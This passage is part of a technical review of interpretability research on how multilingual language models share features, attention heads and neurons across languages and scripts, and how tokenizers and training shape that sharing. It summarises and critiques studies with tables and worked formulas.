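For each language and property, Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 features with the largest effects. The overlap between languages reached 50%, or about 21 of the 32 features when comparing two languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Different properties shared much less, about 14% of their multilingual features on average. Singular and masculine were an exception at 41%, probably because words such as the French "il" mark both.

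The team called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. Removing all these features reduced the average accuracy of the Llama 3 classifiers to 61%, which the paper describes as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of them reduced it to 64%. The classifiers seem to get most of their information from a small number of features that many languages share.

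A classifier can rely on a feature that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also tested whether the features change the model's output. They chose one feature each for number, gender and tense and set it to a multiple of its highest recorded activity while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They then ran the finished translation through the unmodified model and used the classifiers to check whether the translation's grammar had changed. Because the features were no longer being altered, the classifiers' results reflected the text rather than the intervention itself.

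Intervening on a single feature often changed the tense, the number or a pronoun's gender in several languages, although for some properties it often failed. The interventions rarely changed other properties, so they were not simply disrupting grammar in general. These results are stronger evidence of sharing than the classifier results, because the same feature changed the output in different languages.

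For the interventions to work, the researchers had to adjust their strength for each property and language, usually to values that never occur naturally. On ordinary sentences, the model sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on the classifiers had little effect on the output. The measured overlap may be too high because the researchers trained the SAEs on mostly English text. This bias matters less for the translation test, where the result is whether a feature changes the Turkish verb.

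### The same attention heads for the same grammar

Researchers can also look for sharing by identifying which attention heads move the necessary information from one word to another. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, compared English and Chinese in two small models.

The first task was to complete sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research on the English model GPT-2 had shown that some attention heads detect the repeated name, others reduce attention to it, and a third group copies the other name. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, Zhang and colleagues found that nearly the same heads perform these functions in English and Chinese. The correlation between how often each head was active in the two languages was 0.72, compared with 0.48 for a control that paired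 the English task with an unrelated English task. Head activity therefore depended more on the task than on the language, though it was also fairly similar across the unrelated tasks.

They also found very similar circuits in GPT-2 and in a separate model trained only on Chinese. Like the high CKA scores of separately trained models, this similarity doesn't prove sharing. BLOOM provides better evidence of sharing because its English and Chinese circuits used the same individual heads.

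In the second task, the grammar differs between the languages. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", English needs "walked", while the Chinese verb stays the same. In Qwen2 0.5B, one group of heads promoted the right verb in both languages, and removing these heads reduced performance in both. Two other heads promoted past-tense forms and were active mainly in English. When the researchers removed the MLP blocks of the last few layers, the model's top prediction was the correct verb in 18% of English sentences, down from 58%. In Chinese, the figure stayed at about 25%. The model appears to use shared parts to choose the verb and additional parts to give it an English ending. Some doubt remains because the model got most of the Chinese sentences wrong even before the blocks were removed.

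In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (August 2026), Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They studied agreement, the change in a verb's form to match its subject. Twenty-four of the languages mark agreement in the cases tested. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish don't, and English does only in forms such as "she speaks".

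The prompts name a verb, ask for its present tense and give a pronoun. For the Spanish verb "meter" (to put), the model has to continue "yo met" with "o" and "tú met" with "es". Gidi and colleagues ran the "yo" prompt but replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the "tú" prompt. They then measured how far the model's preference moved towards "es":

recovery = (D_patched − D_yo) / (D_tú − D_yo)

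where D is the score for "es" minus the score for "o". If D is 4 on the "tú" prompt and −4 on the "yo" prompt, and replacing one head's output raises it from −4 to −2, that head recovers 2/8, or 25%, of the difference.

Repeating this for every head gives a map of which heads matter. Among languages that mark agreement, the maps for two languages in the same model had an average correlation of 0.59. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the change of person or number, and individual pairs of languages varied widely. The languages share part of the mechanism but fall well short of using one circuit, and the degree of sharing had no simple relationship with model size.

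To include languages without agreement, the researchers also measured the increase in the score of the correct verb form alone. Languages that mark agreement were more similar to each other than to those that don't. In all six models, English became more similar to the languages that mark agreement when the sentence called for the ending "-s". Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share circuits across any languages that need the same grammatical operation.

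The conclusion is plausible, but the second measure may exaggerate the contrast. In Swedish the verb is "talar" (speak) for every person, so changing the pronoun leaves little for any head to restore. When all the effects are small, much of the map is noise, so it correlates poorly with any other map. Noise could also explain why the languages without agreement were not very similar even to each other, and why English became more similar to the rest just when its verb form changed.

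The maps also don't show whether a head helps or hinders the correct form. A head that promotes the right ending in Spanish and suppresses it in Finnish counts as equally important in both. Attention patterns provide some evidence that the heads do similar work, since the important heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun in languages with agreement and only 18% in the others. A more direct test would be to copy a head's output from a Spanish prompt into an Italian one. If the Italian verb changed to the matching person, the model would be using the same signal, as well as the same head, for both languages.

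### Features that recur but have little effect

Brinkmann and colleagues selected features by their effect on a classifier. A simpler method is to select features that are active in every language tested. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined how often such features affect the output. They looked for features that start a translation in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, following a method that *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) had applied only to translation from English.

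The team searched for features in four settings: English to Chinese with an English instruction, Chinese to English with a Chinese instruction, and Chinese to Japanese with either instruction. A feature qualified if it was strongly active on most examples and removing it changed the hidden state in a consistent direction. Each model had 22 features that qualified in all four settings, though the matching count is a coincidence.

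Nguyen and colleagues then doubled each feature's activity or switched it off on 862 new examples. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The unmodified models scored between 62 and 78 points in these settings. If a feature starts a translation, doubling it should raise the score and switching it off should lower the score. The table shows the range of score changes across the four settings for five of the features.

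| Feature | Doubled | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, number 5717 | +2.3 to +5.2 | −5.9 to −0.5 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, number 348 | −19.7 to −2.0 | −12.1 to +3.0 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, number 2456 | +0.6 to +2.2 | −4.2 to −3.3 |
| Gemma 3, layer 18, number 11066 | +0.6 to +1.0 | −2.0 to −0.5 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, number 273 | −6.4 to −1.4 | −19.7 to −10.5 |

According to the paper, only feature 5717 in Gemma 2 and feature 2456 in Gemma 3 behave as expected. Both still worked when the team added Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese, for a total of 23 settings. In all 23, doubling the Gemma 2 feature improved translation and removing it made translation worse. The Gemma 3 feature had the same effects in all but one setting, though some of the improvements were very small.

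The Gemma 2 feature seems to affect whether the model translates at all. When asked to translate from English to Chinese, the unmodified model failed to answer in Chinese 36% of the time, often commenting on the text in English instead. Doubling the feature reduced this to 22%, and switching it off raised it to 53%. Doubling it had little effect on summarising or finding names in a text, so the effect isn't a general improvement in the model's performance in other languages.

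The claim that only one feature works fits Gemma 2 better than Gemma 3. In Gemma 3, six of the other 21 features, including feature 11066, also changed the score in the expected direction in all eight tests, though usually by about a point or less. The model clearly depends on feature 273, since removing it did far more damage than removing the feature the paper singles out. But doubling it also did harm, so it doesn't act like a switch for translation. The results show that most recurring features have small or inconsistent effects on translation, while a few have large effects of a different kind.

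Recurrence is still a useful filter. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 contain more than 400,000 features, and the search narrowed them to 22, including the one the researchers were looking for. They also tested 20 features that qualified only when the criteria included English-to-Chinese translation and that did not recur in all four settings. Doubling the best of these raised the score by just 0.65 points.

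But recurrence can't show which of the remaining features matter, or for what. A feature may recur because every translation prompt has a similar layout, or because it contributes to something that a translation score doesn't measure. Feature splitting can also cause the search to miss a shared mechanism. Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so several features with weak individual effects could still be important together.

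The same limits apply to feature overlap, which counts every shared feature equally. Two models could have the same overlap between English and Chinese even if most of the shared features affected one model's answers and only a few affected the other's.

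## Whether the overlap follows meaning, or script and word splitting

The word "information" is spelled the same in English and French and has nearly the same meaning in both. An English text that contains it can therefore share tokens with its French translation, and features that respond to those tokens will be active in both texts. English and French also share an alphabet, most names and many other such words, so some of the overlap in features between the two languages might come from spelling instead of meaning.

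The unrelated-text baseline removes only part of this effect. It accounts for what almost any English and French texts share, such as commas and common letter patterns. A shared word such as "information" can still add to the overlap, because it appears in the translation but probably not in an unrelated paragraph. English and Chinese are a better pair because they share few tokens apart from numbers and occasional foreign names.

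Word splitting can make the overlap look smaller. A model that is still reassembling Arabic words in its early layers may seem to share fewer features between Arabic and other languages there than it would with a better tokenizer. To separate the effects of script and word splitting from those of meaning, researchers need texts in which the spelling or the splitting changes but the content stays the same.

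### One language in two alphabets

Serbian speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters. "The cat drinks milk" is "Mačka pije mleko" in Latin and "Мачка пије млеко" in Cyrillic. A program can convert the Cyrillic version into the Latin one by fixed rules without losing anything, so the two have the same words, grammar and meaning. But their word tokens differ completely, because computers store even letters that look alike, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", as different characters.

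Karne (March 2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this property to test whether SAE features depend on spelling. The test set has 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, written in English and in Serbian in both alphabets. Karne recorded which features were active at the last token of each text in five Gemma 3 models and averaged the results across the models.

| Pair of sentences | Feature overlap |
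|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in both alphabets | 0.58 |
| Serbian original in one alphabet, its paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

The last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, which is the same in both alphabets and probably adds to the overlap. But it would add to the overlap of unrelated sentences too, so it can't explain the difference between 0.58 and 0.28. Paraphrases in the same language and alphabet had an average overlap of 0.54, so changing the alphabet altered the features slightly less than changing the wording did.

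The overlap might arise because the model memorised Serbian texts that websites publish in both alphabets. Karne argues that the second row of the table counts against this, because a model is unlikely to have seen a sentence in one alphabet alongside its paraphrase in the other. The model could still have learned from these websites which Cyrillic words correspond to which Latin ones. That would explain how the shared features formed, but would not mean that they are absent.

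### Script, wording and language separately

The study used only thirty sentences and didn't compare the effect of script with that of language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) followed in June with a larger sample of 300 professionally translated sentences from news, educational texts and travel guides. It also added Russian, which uses Cyrillic. Claude wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE of about 16,000 features at each layer.

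The table shows the average overlap over all layers. The last column converts each overlap into the number of features two texts would share if each activated 22, which is about the average at layer 31.

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin | 0.73 | about 19 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
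| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | about 15 |
| All three | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | about 12 |
| All three and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | about 5 |

The most direct evidence that the overlap doesn't depend on spelling comes from comparing an English sentence with a Russian paraphrase. The two differ in alphabet, vocabulary and sentence structure, yet their feature overlap is 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. It peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, as expected if these layers represent concepts. A shared alphabet contributes little. A Serbian sentence in Cyrillic overlapped far less with an unrelated Russian sentence in Cyrillic than with its own Latin version.

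The order of the first three rows may depend on which languages were tested. Serbian and Russian are closely related and have many similar words, so 0.50 probably understates the effect of changing the language. The wording test used only English, where the model has had the most training in recognising paraphrases.

Dictionary size does not explain the pattern. When Karne used SAEs with about 262,000 features, the overlaps fell, but their ranking and their changes across layers stayed nearly the same. The ranking also held in smaller Gemma 3 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, where the overlap between the two Serbian scripts was only 0.48.

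The choice of token matters more. Averaging over all tokens in the sentence preserved the order but gave erratic results across layers, and only the last token clearly separated related texts from unrelated ones. The findings therefore apply to the model's state after it has read the whole sentence, and may not hold at every earlier word.

Karne also tested whether word splitting affects the overlap. Gemma's tokenizer uses 2.26 tokens per word for Serbian in Cyrillic and 1.98 for the same text in Latin script. Sentences with a larger difference in token count had slightly lower overlap between scripts, but this explained only about 3% of the variation. The test compared token counts, not where the tokenizer splits words, which can differ even when the counts are equal. The two versions share no word tokens, so shared tokens can't explain an overlap of 0.73.

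### Features that drop out in Serbian

Individual features have a weakness that is not visible in the averages. Karne tested feature labels that language models had written for Neuronpedia, an online directory. The test included only features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. If such a feature represents its concept in every language, it should also be active on the Serbian translation.

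The table shows how often the features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features were inactive about four times as often in Serbian as on the English paraphrase. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because the features were selected for being active in English and Russian, regardless of their activity in Serbian. The gap between the two Serbian scripts isn't affected, since neither was used in the selection. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

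Meaning can't explain a difference between two spellings of the same sentence. Karne suggests that training data causes it. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large collection of web text, and by one estimate about 70% of Serbian online is in Latin letters. These figures fit the order of the columns, but the study did not vary the training data, and Gemma's training data may have different proportions.

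A manual check of 60 cases where a feature was inactive in Serbian makes the failures look less serious. In 92% of the cases, the feature's label at least partly matched the texts that activated it most. But the concept in the label was at least partly present in the Serbian sentence in only 58%. In the other 42%, something else must have activated the feature in English and Russian, so its inactivity in Serbian doesn't mean that the model missed the concept in the label. One person made these judgments and could see which script each case came from.

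A related feature may also have activated instead. If "Olympic athletes" is inactive but "sports" is active, the model has kept the topic but lost some detail about the skier. Even so, the results suggest that features are language-agnostic to varying degrees. A feature that activates in English and Russian may activate less reliably in a language that is less common in the training data, and even less reliably in that language's rarer script.

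### The case that models encode script

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used a program to romanise sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese, converting them into Latin letters. They then looked for neurons and SAE features that belong to each language in both the original script and the romanised text, and compared the two sets.

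The two groups had little in common, with an overlap typically below 0.3. The overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced another largely separate group. The result also held for larger models, with eight and nine billion parameters. These models could translate romanised text fairly well, so the separation is not simply a failure to understand it.

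The studies seem to conflict mostly because they count different things. Karne counts every feature active at the end of a sentence. Before making their comparison, Verma and colleagues measure how evenly each neuron or feature is active across languages, and keep only those active mainly in one or a few. They would therefore exclude a feature for milk that responds equally to Hindi, romanised Hindi and English.

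Suppose a Hindi text activates 100 features in each of two scripts, and 80 of them are the same. The overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. If 10 of the features in each script are specific to Hindi, and only two of these are common to both scripts, the overlap among Hindi-specific features in the same model is 2/18, or 0.11. Selecting only language-specific features also makes the low overlap with English less surprising, since it excludes most features that work in many languages.

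Serbian speakers write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so a model has probably seen plenty of each. But Karne argues that romanised text is mostly artificial and rare in training data, so a low overlap could reflect unfamiliar text as much as a new script. Romanisation can also lose information. For example, many Chinese characters share a pronunciation and become identical in Latin letters.

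In a second experiment, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence, and many of the language-specific features stayed the same. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Japanese, the feature overlap between normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7. These features therefore depend much more on which characters and words appear than on word order. This makes sense for features that identify the language, because a few Thai characters are enough to recognise Thai.

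Simple linear models could predict a language's family, grammar and sounds better from the neurons common to its original and romanised forms than from neurons tied to one script. Even among neurons chosen for being specific to certain languages, those that work across scripts seem to contain more information about the language itself.

The team then replaced the activity of neurons tied to Hindi's own script with the average for English, and Llama 3.2 1B switched to fluent English. The same replacement in neurons common to both forms of Hindi had only a small effect. These results fit a model that uses some neurons to set the output language and others for content common to several languages.

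The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that neurons unaffected by changes in script or word order are necessary for stable generation. The evidence for word order is good, since switching off the neurons that stayed the same after shuffling raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 2.79 times its normal level in Hindi, compared with 1.06 times for random neurons. For script, replacing Hindi activity with English activity had little effect, but this doesn't show that the neurons are necessary. If they function the same way in both languages, the replacement should change little, however important they are.

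Verma and colleagues describe their results as complementing the evidence for shared meaning, which is a more accurate description than their title. The studies consistently show that some units depend on script and others work across scripts. A tension remains because, in Karne's first study, unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets overlapped more than unrelated Serbian and English sentences. This suggests that the model has features for Serbian that don't depend on the alphabet. Applying Verma and colleagues' selection method to the two Serbian scripts would show how many of the model's Serbian features are of this kind.

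### Spelling and sound in a translation model

To study many more languages than Serbian, Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, used a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The model's encoder turns a sentence into hidden states, and its decoder writes the translation from them. Training on translated sentences directly encourages the encoder to represent equivalent sentences similarly. General language models learn mainly by continuing text, which doesn't directly encourage this. High similarity in NLLB-200 therefore doesn't establish that it would also occur in Claude or Gemma.

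The study covers 135 languages and 101 basic concepts from the Swadesh list, such as "water", "night" and "dog". Linguists use the list because languages rarely borrow these words. Mathewson put each word into the English sentence "I saw a … near the river" and took the hidden states of that word. Each concept's score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of languages, after a correction for the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. Scores ranged from 0.12 for "louse" to 0.91 for "night".

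If similarity came from spelling, concepts with similar words across languages should have higher scores. In the 92 languages with Latin script, spelling explained only 1.2% of the variation between concepts, and sound explained almost none. The type of concept, such as people, nature or pronouns, explained 25.4%. However, few of the words on the list resemble each other across languages, so spelling similarity varies little and even a real effect would be hard to detect.

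Spelling may matter when words are spelled more alike, as loanwords are. Words like "coffee", "radio" and "internet" were about twice as similar in spelling across languages as the basic words. Before the correction, their average score was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the basic words in the same 39 languages. Mathewson attributes this to shared word pieces. Another possibility is that "internet" has a more uniform meaning across languages than "we" or "lie".

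A separate test compares languages with different scripts, where common letters can't help. It uses the words on their own, without the English sentence, and divides the average distance between concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept:

ratio = (distance between concepts) / (distance between translations)

A ratio near 1 means that translations are no closer together than different concepts. The ratio was 1.15 at first, barely above the 1.01 for shuffled data, because each language's words were offset in their own direction. After Mathewson subtracted each language's average hidden state, the ratio rose to 2.46. It was slightly higher, at 2.60, for pairs of languages with different scripts, so shared letters can't explain why translations are close together. The correction is large, though, and the low initial ratio shows how much the encoder also represents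 the language of an isolated word.

Word splitting had a clearer effect than spelling. Concrete nouns from the basic list were more similar across languages than other nouns such as "hammer" and "basket", although the two groups had nearly the same spelling similarity. The tokenizer split the basic nouns into 1.73 pieces on average and the others into 2.21. The difference disappeared once Mathewson accounted for the number of pieces.

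Mathewson concludes that shorter words have more compact representations, which the model can align more easily. But words that the tokenizer keeps whole are usually also common, so the model gets more training on them. A study of one finished model can't separate these explanations, so researchers have to train the model again with a different tokenizer.

### Changing only the tokenizer

Von Rad and colleagues did this in the experiment that found better alignment without better transfer. They trained some of their 39 models on one language and the others on English plus one of German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had about 65,000 tokens, but the number of languages sharing them varied from 419 to 20, five or just the two in the model. With fewer languages, each gets more tokens of its own, and the tokenizer splits its words less.

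Models whose tokenizers covered fewer languages generally had higher MEXA scores, which measure how often a sentence is closest to its own translation. Nearly all of the gain was in layers 0 to 8 of 16, and scores in layers 9 to 15 were high with every tokenizer. When the tokenizer covered fewer languages, correct answers to factual questions also became readable with the logit lens at earlier layers, which suggests that the models spent fewer layers assembling words.

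French and Chinese did not fully follow the trend. French scores hardly changed between the 20-language and five-language tokenizers, and Chinese scored lower with the two-language tokenizer than with the five-language one. The team suggests that a fairly small set of characters already covers most written Chinese, so extra tokens go to longer combinations that help less.

A better tokenizer also improves the model in general, partly because the same number of tokens covers more text. This could have raised the alignment scores indirectly. When the team statistically controlled for model quality, about three quarters of the tokenizer's effect on alignment remained.

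To measure transfer, they compared each bilingual model with a model that had seen the same amount of one of its languages and nothing else:

transfer = (L_alone − L_bilingual) / L_alone

where L is the prediction error on new text in that language. If the error falls from 2.00 to 1.98 when English is added, transfer is 1%. A negative value means that the second language did harm, perhaps because the two compete for the model's limited capacity.

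Adding English helped French the most, made little difference to German and slightly harmed Arabic and Chinese. This order was the same with all four tokenizers. Adding a second language made the models about 2.6% worse at English on average. Better tokenizers did not reliably change either result.

They did change where the models store facts. For each fact, the team found the 100 neurons that contributed most to the answer in each language. The team then switched off the English set and compared the damage to the French answer with the damage from switching off the French set. Because switching off neurons for any fact does some harm, they subtracted from both figures the damage caused by switching off neurons for a different fact. If the French set causes damage of 8, the English set 5 and the sets for another fact 4 each, the score is (5 − 4)/(8 − 4), or 0.25.

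The French score rose from 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.56 with a two-language tokenizer, and the Arabic score rose from 0.10 to 0.33. Chinese improved little. The German score rose from 0.51 to 0.61 because the damage from the German neurons fell more than the damage from the English neurons, which increased the ratio. The French and Arabic results suggest that a tokenizer can affect whether two languages use the same neurons for a fact, as well as how similar their hidden states look.

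Transfer from English was higher for French and German than for Arabic and Chinese, even with tokenizers that treated the languages fairly, so poor tokenization doesn't fully explain weak transfer between scripts. But Arabic and Chinese also differ from English in grammar and vocabulary, and with only two language pairs in each group, the experiment can't separate these differences from script. Researchers could test the effect of script more cleanly in Serbian by training one model on Cyrillic text and another on the same text plus new Serbian text in Latin letters, then comparing their predictions in Cyrillic.

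Two things could explain why languages can share more neurons for facts without helping each other more. First, the measure of transfer averages prediction error over all kinds of text, where most words don't depend on a particular fact, so a gain in factual knowledge could be too small to notice. Second, translations already matched well in the later layers with every tokenizer, so better tokens mainly made the languages similar in earlier layers. If transfer depends mostly on the later layers, this would add little. The result comes from one model size with one training run per setting, and it doesn't show what would happen to transfer if the later layers were poorly aligned.

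## How shared representations form during training

Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text, not for treating "milk" and "lait" alike, yet finished models share many features between languages. The main explanations are that a model has limited capacity, so storing everything separately for each language would be wasteful, and that texts in different languages describe the same world.

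### Why predicting text could lead to sharing

Sharing concepts across languages can reduce the number of links a model needs to store facts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the training texts state the same 10,000 facts about 1,000 things in each of five languages. If the model attaches facts directly to words, it needs 50,000 links. If it attaches them to shared concepts, it needs 10,000 links for the facts and 5,000 to connect each concept to its five words, or 15,000 in total. With only one fact about each thing, sharing would require 6,000 links instead of 5,000. The saving grows with the number of facts about each concept.

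Sharing features across languages can speed up learning. When training on French text improves a feature for milk that the model also uses in English, its predictions improve in both languages. This should help most in languages with little training text.

Sharing representations across languages helps a model only if the languages have something in common to learn. English and French texts both describe cats drinking milk and cows producing it, so "lait" occurs near "chat" and "vache" much as "milk" occurs near "cat" and "cow". These patterns could lead a model to arrange its concepts similarly in both languages, but they don't explain why it would also represent those concepts along the same directions. The model's limited capacity might explain that.

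### Sharing without common words

Much of the early research used multilingual BERT, a model that Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. BERT learns to fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text. When researchers trained it further on a task using only English examples, it could often do the same task in other languages. Several groups, including Pires and colleagues (2019), suggested that words like "DNA" and "Paris", which have the same spelling and meaning in many languages, lead the model to represent those languages in similar ways.

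In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) tested whether models need shared words to transfer what they learn in one language to another. They trained similar models on English plus French, Russian or Chinese. In one version, they added a language label to every token, so that the English "Paris" and the French "Paris" became unrelated tokens. These models then learned from English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average accuracy in the other three languages was 69.1%, compared with 70.2% for models with the usual shared vocabulary, so shared words helped a little but weren't necessary for transfer.

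Separating the layers hurt performance much more. The models had eight layers, and giving each language its own copy of the first three lowered average accuracy by 3.4 points. Separating the first six lowered it by 22.6 points and left accuracy in Chinese at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

Wu and colleagues conclude that transfer requires only some shared parameters in the top layers. This is less well supported for Russian and Chinese, where two shared layers were hardly enough. The test also requires some sharing at the top, because the part of the model that produces the answer takes its input from the last layer. The models with separate layers could adapt only their shared layers to the English task, which may have caused part of the drop in performance. These limitations make the result for layers less certain than the result for common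 words.

The team's explanation is that the model would represent the languages in similar shapes anyway, and saves capacity by lining them up.

### What spare capacity does to sharing

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, studied the role of model capacity directly. They created a second language, "Fake-English", from an easy-to-read English New Testament of 228,000 words by adding 2,048 to every token's ID, so the two languages have the same grammar and content but no tokens in common. They trained a small BERT with hidden states of 64 numbers and a large one with 768, and scored each on how often words and sentences were closest to their counterparts in the other language, with 1 meaning always.

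Other experiments made sharing harder. BERT adds a code for each token's position to its hidden state, and normally uses the same position codes for every language. In some models, Fake-English had its own position codes. In others, it also had its own special tokens, such as the one that marks a hidden word, and training no longer replaced words in one language with random words from the other.

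| Change to the model | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position codes | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| All three changes | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The large model matched the two languages less well in every row, as expected if spare capacity makes a model less likely to share representations between languages. Without the other changes, though, the difference was modest and came entirely from single words; the large model matched whole sentences at least as well as the small one. Dufter and Schütze also trained the large model with a learning rate 20 times lower, so size was not the only difference between the models.

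The second row is more striking because the large model with separate position codes put English and Fake-English in different places, even though their structure is identical. Similar structure is evidently not enough to make a model use the same directions for two languages.

If models share representations because they are short of capacity, adding parameters should reduce sharing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that sharing grows with scale. But capacity probably matters relative to the amount of training text. By a rough count, the large BERT had 85 million parameters for less than half a million words, which it nearly memorised. The main five-language models of Harrasse and colleagues had about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers often increase the amount of text along with the size of the model, so a larger model may have no more spare capacity than a smaller one.

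A model can also be too small or too shallow to form concepts that languages could share. *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (2020) reports that K and colleagues found large effects of depth and total number of parameters on cross-lingual ability, and Dufter and Schütze cite the same work as evidence that the model needs to be deep. Sharing might therefore rise with size at first, then fall once the model has more capacity than the text requires. Only comparisons between models of different sizes can show where current models are on such a curve.

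The content and grammar of the texts mattered at least as much as capacity. When English and Fake-English came from different halves of the New Testament, the small model's score fell from 0.70 to 0.25. Part of this fall may be because each language had only half as much text, since the model's predictions also got worse. When the researchers reversed the word order of every Fake-English sentence, the score fell to 0.01. This is an extreme case, since no real language exactly reverses English word order, but it shows that shared meaning alone didn't lead the model to form shared representations.

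### Concept neurons in BLOOM over the course of training

If a model shares concepts across languages to save capacity, sharing should increase as it learns more. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, using checkpoints of BLOOM-560M that its developers saved during training.

They first trained simple classifiers to predict the language of a text from one token's hidden state. After 1,000 training steps, the classifiers did well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, accuracy was only 57% at the first layer and low again around layer 14 of 24, but it recovered towards the output. The hidden states had become less language-specific in the layers where information about the language is least needed.

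The researchers then looked for neurons that detect a concept. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they collected English sentences with and without the concept and translated them by machine. They ranked the sentences by a neuron's highest activity in each, and scored the ranking with average precision:

score = average, over the sentences with the concept, of (concept sentences ranked this high or higher) / (all sentences ranked this high or higher)

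Suppose two of five sentences are about earthquakes, and a neuron ranks them first and third. The two fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, so the score, which is their average, is 0.83. A perfect detector would rank them first and second and score 1.

Early in training, a neuron's scores for the same concept in different languages were only weakly related, but became much more similar later. By the end, roughly 83 of the top 500 neurons for a concept in one language, about a sixth, were also in the top 500 for that concept in another. The model has about 100,000 neurons in its MLP blocks, so two random sets of 500 would share two or three. However, some neurons may respond to many concepts, so the overlap between different concepts, such as "earthquake" in Spanish and "joy" in Chinese, would be a stricter baseline than chance.

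The increase was concentrated in layers 10 to 17. The first layer had many concept detectors early in training, but they didn't match well across languages. They probably responded to particular words, which is enough to detect a concept in one language.

Riemenschneider and Frank took the 500 neurons that best identified a concept in Spanish, set them to their typical activity on sentences containing that concept, and had the model generate text from an empty prompt. After 10,000 training steps, activating the earthquake neurons produced Spanish text about tremors. After 400,000 steps, it produced mostly English text, including a report of strong earthquakes in Japan. The neurons apparently no longer determined the language, so the model defaulted to its most common one.

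The evidence about the texts' meaning is weaker than the evidence about their language, because the researchers counted the languages of 100 texts per concept but illustrated the content with only a few examples. In one example, late neurons for "joy" chosen from Chinese sentences produced praise for photographs, which fits the concept only loosely. Neurons chosen from Swahili sentences did not produce Swahili at any stage, so the change from source language to English can't be seen in Swahili.

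Riemenschneider and Frank interpret the trend as compression: the model memorises separate representations, then merges them as it runs short of capacity. The observations would also fit a simpler explanation. A model that has learned little may rely on word forms, which differ between languages, and only later learn the meanings that languages share. Sharing would then increase even if the model had capacity to spare. The team saw the same trends in a BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters. Comparing when the two models merge their representations would help distinguish the explanations, because the larger model should run short of capacity later.

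### Two properties of the data that keep languages apart

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied the role of training data rather than model capacity. They trained many tiny models, mostly with about two million parameters, on the places and years of birth and death of invented people. Each "language" was a set of sentence templates made of random tokens. In one dataset, "1922 cel 117 Aaliyah Anderson top Barcel Sheffield" in the first language and "Aaliyah Anderson hat Aust meet V from Wh Sheffield" in the second both mean that Anderson was born in Sheffield.

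The models saw some facts in both languages and the rest in only one. The researchers then tested the single-language facts in the other language. Every model recalled more than 99% of facts in the language it had learned them in, even when the phrasing was new. Accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, so a model's accuracy within a language did not predict how well it would transfer facts.

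To see why, Blum and colleagues compared hidden states just before the answer:

unification = average of (similarity of a fact's hidden states across languages) / (similarity of its hidden states within a language)

One score for shared representations divides the average cosine similarity between phrasings of a fact in different languages by the average within a language. If phrasings of Anderson's birthplace average 0.6 across languages and 0.8 within a language, the score is 0.75. Over many models, the score's correlation with cross-lingual accuracy was 0.97. It should be interpreted alongside ordinary accuracy, because an untrained model, which doesn't distinguish the languages, also scores about 1.

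The models that later transferred facts badly went through an early phase when hidden states were more similar for sentences in the same language than for sentences with the same meaning. The researchers suspected that this happens when the language helps predict the answer and is easy to recognise.

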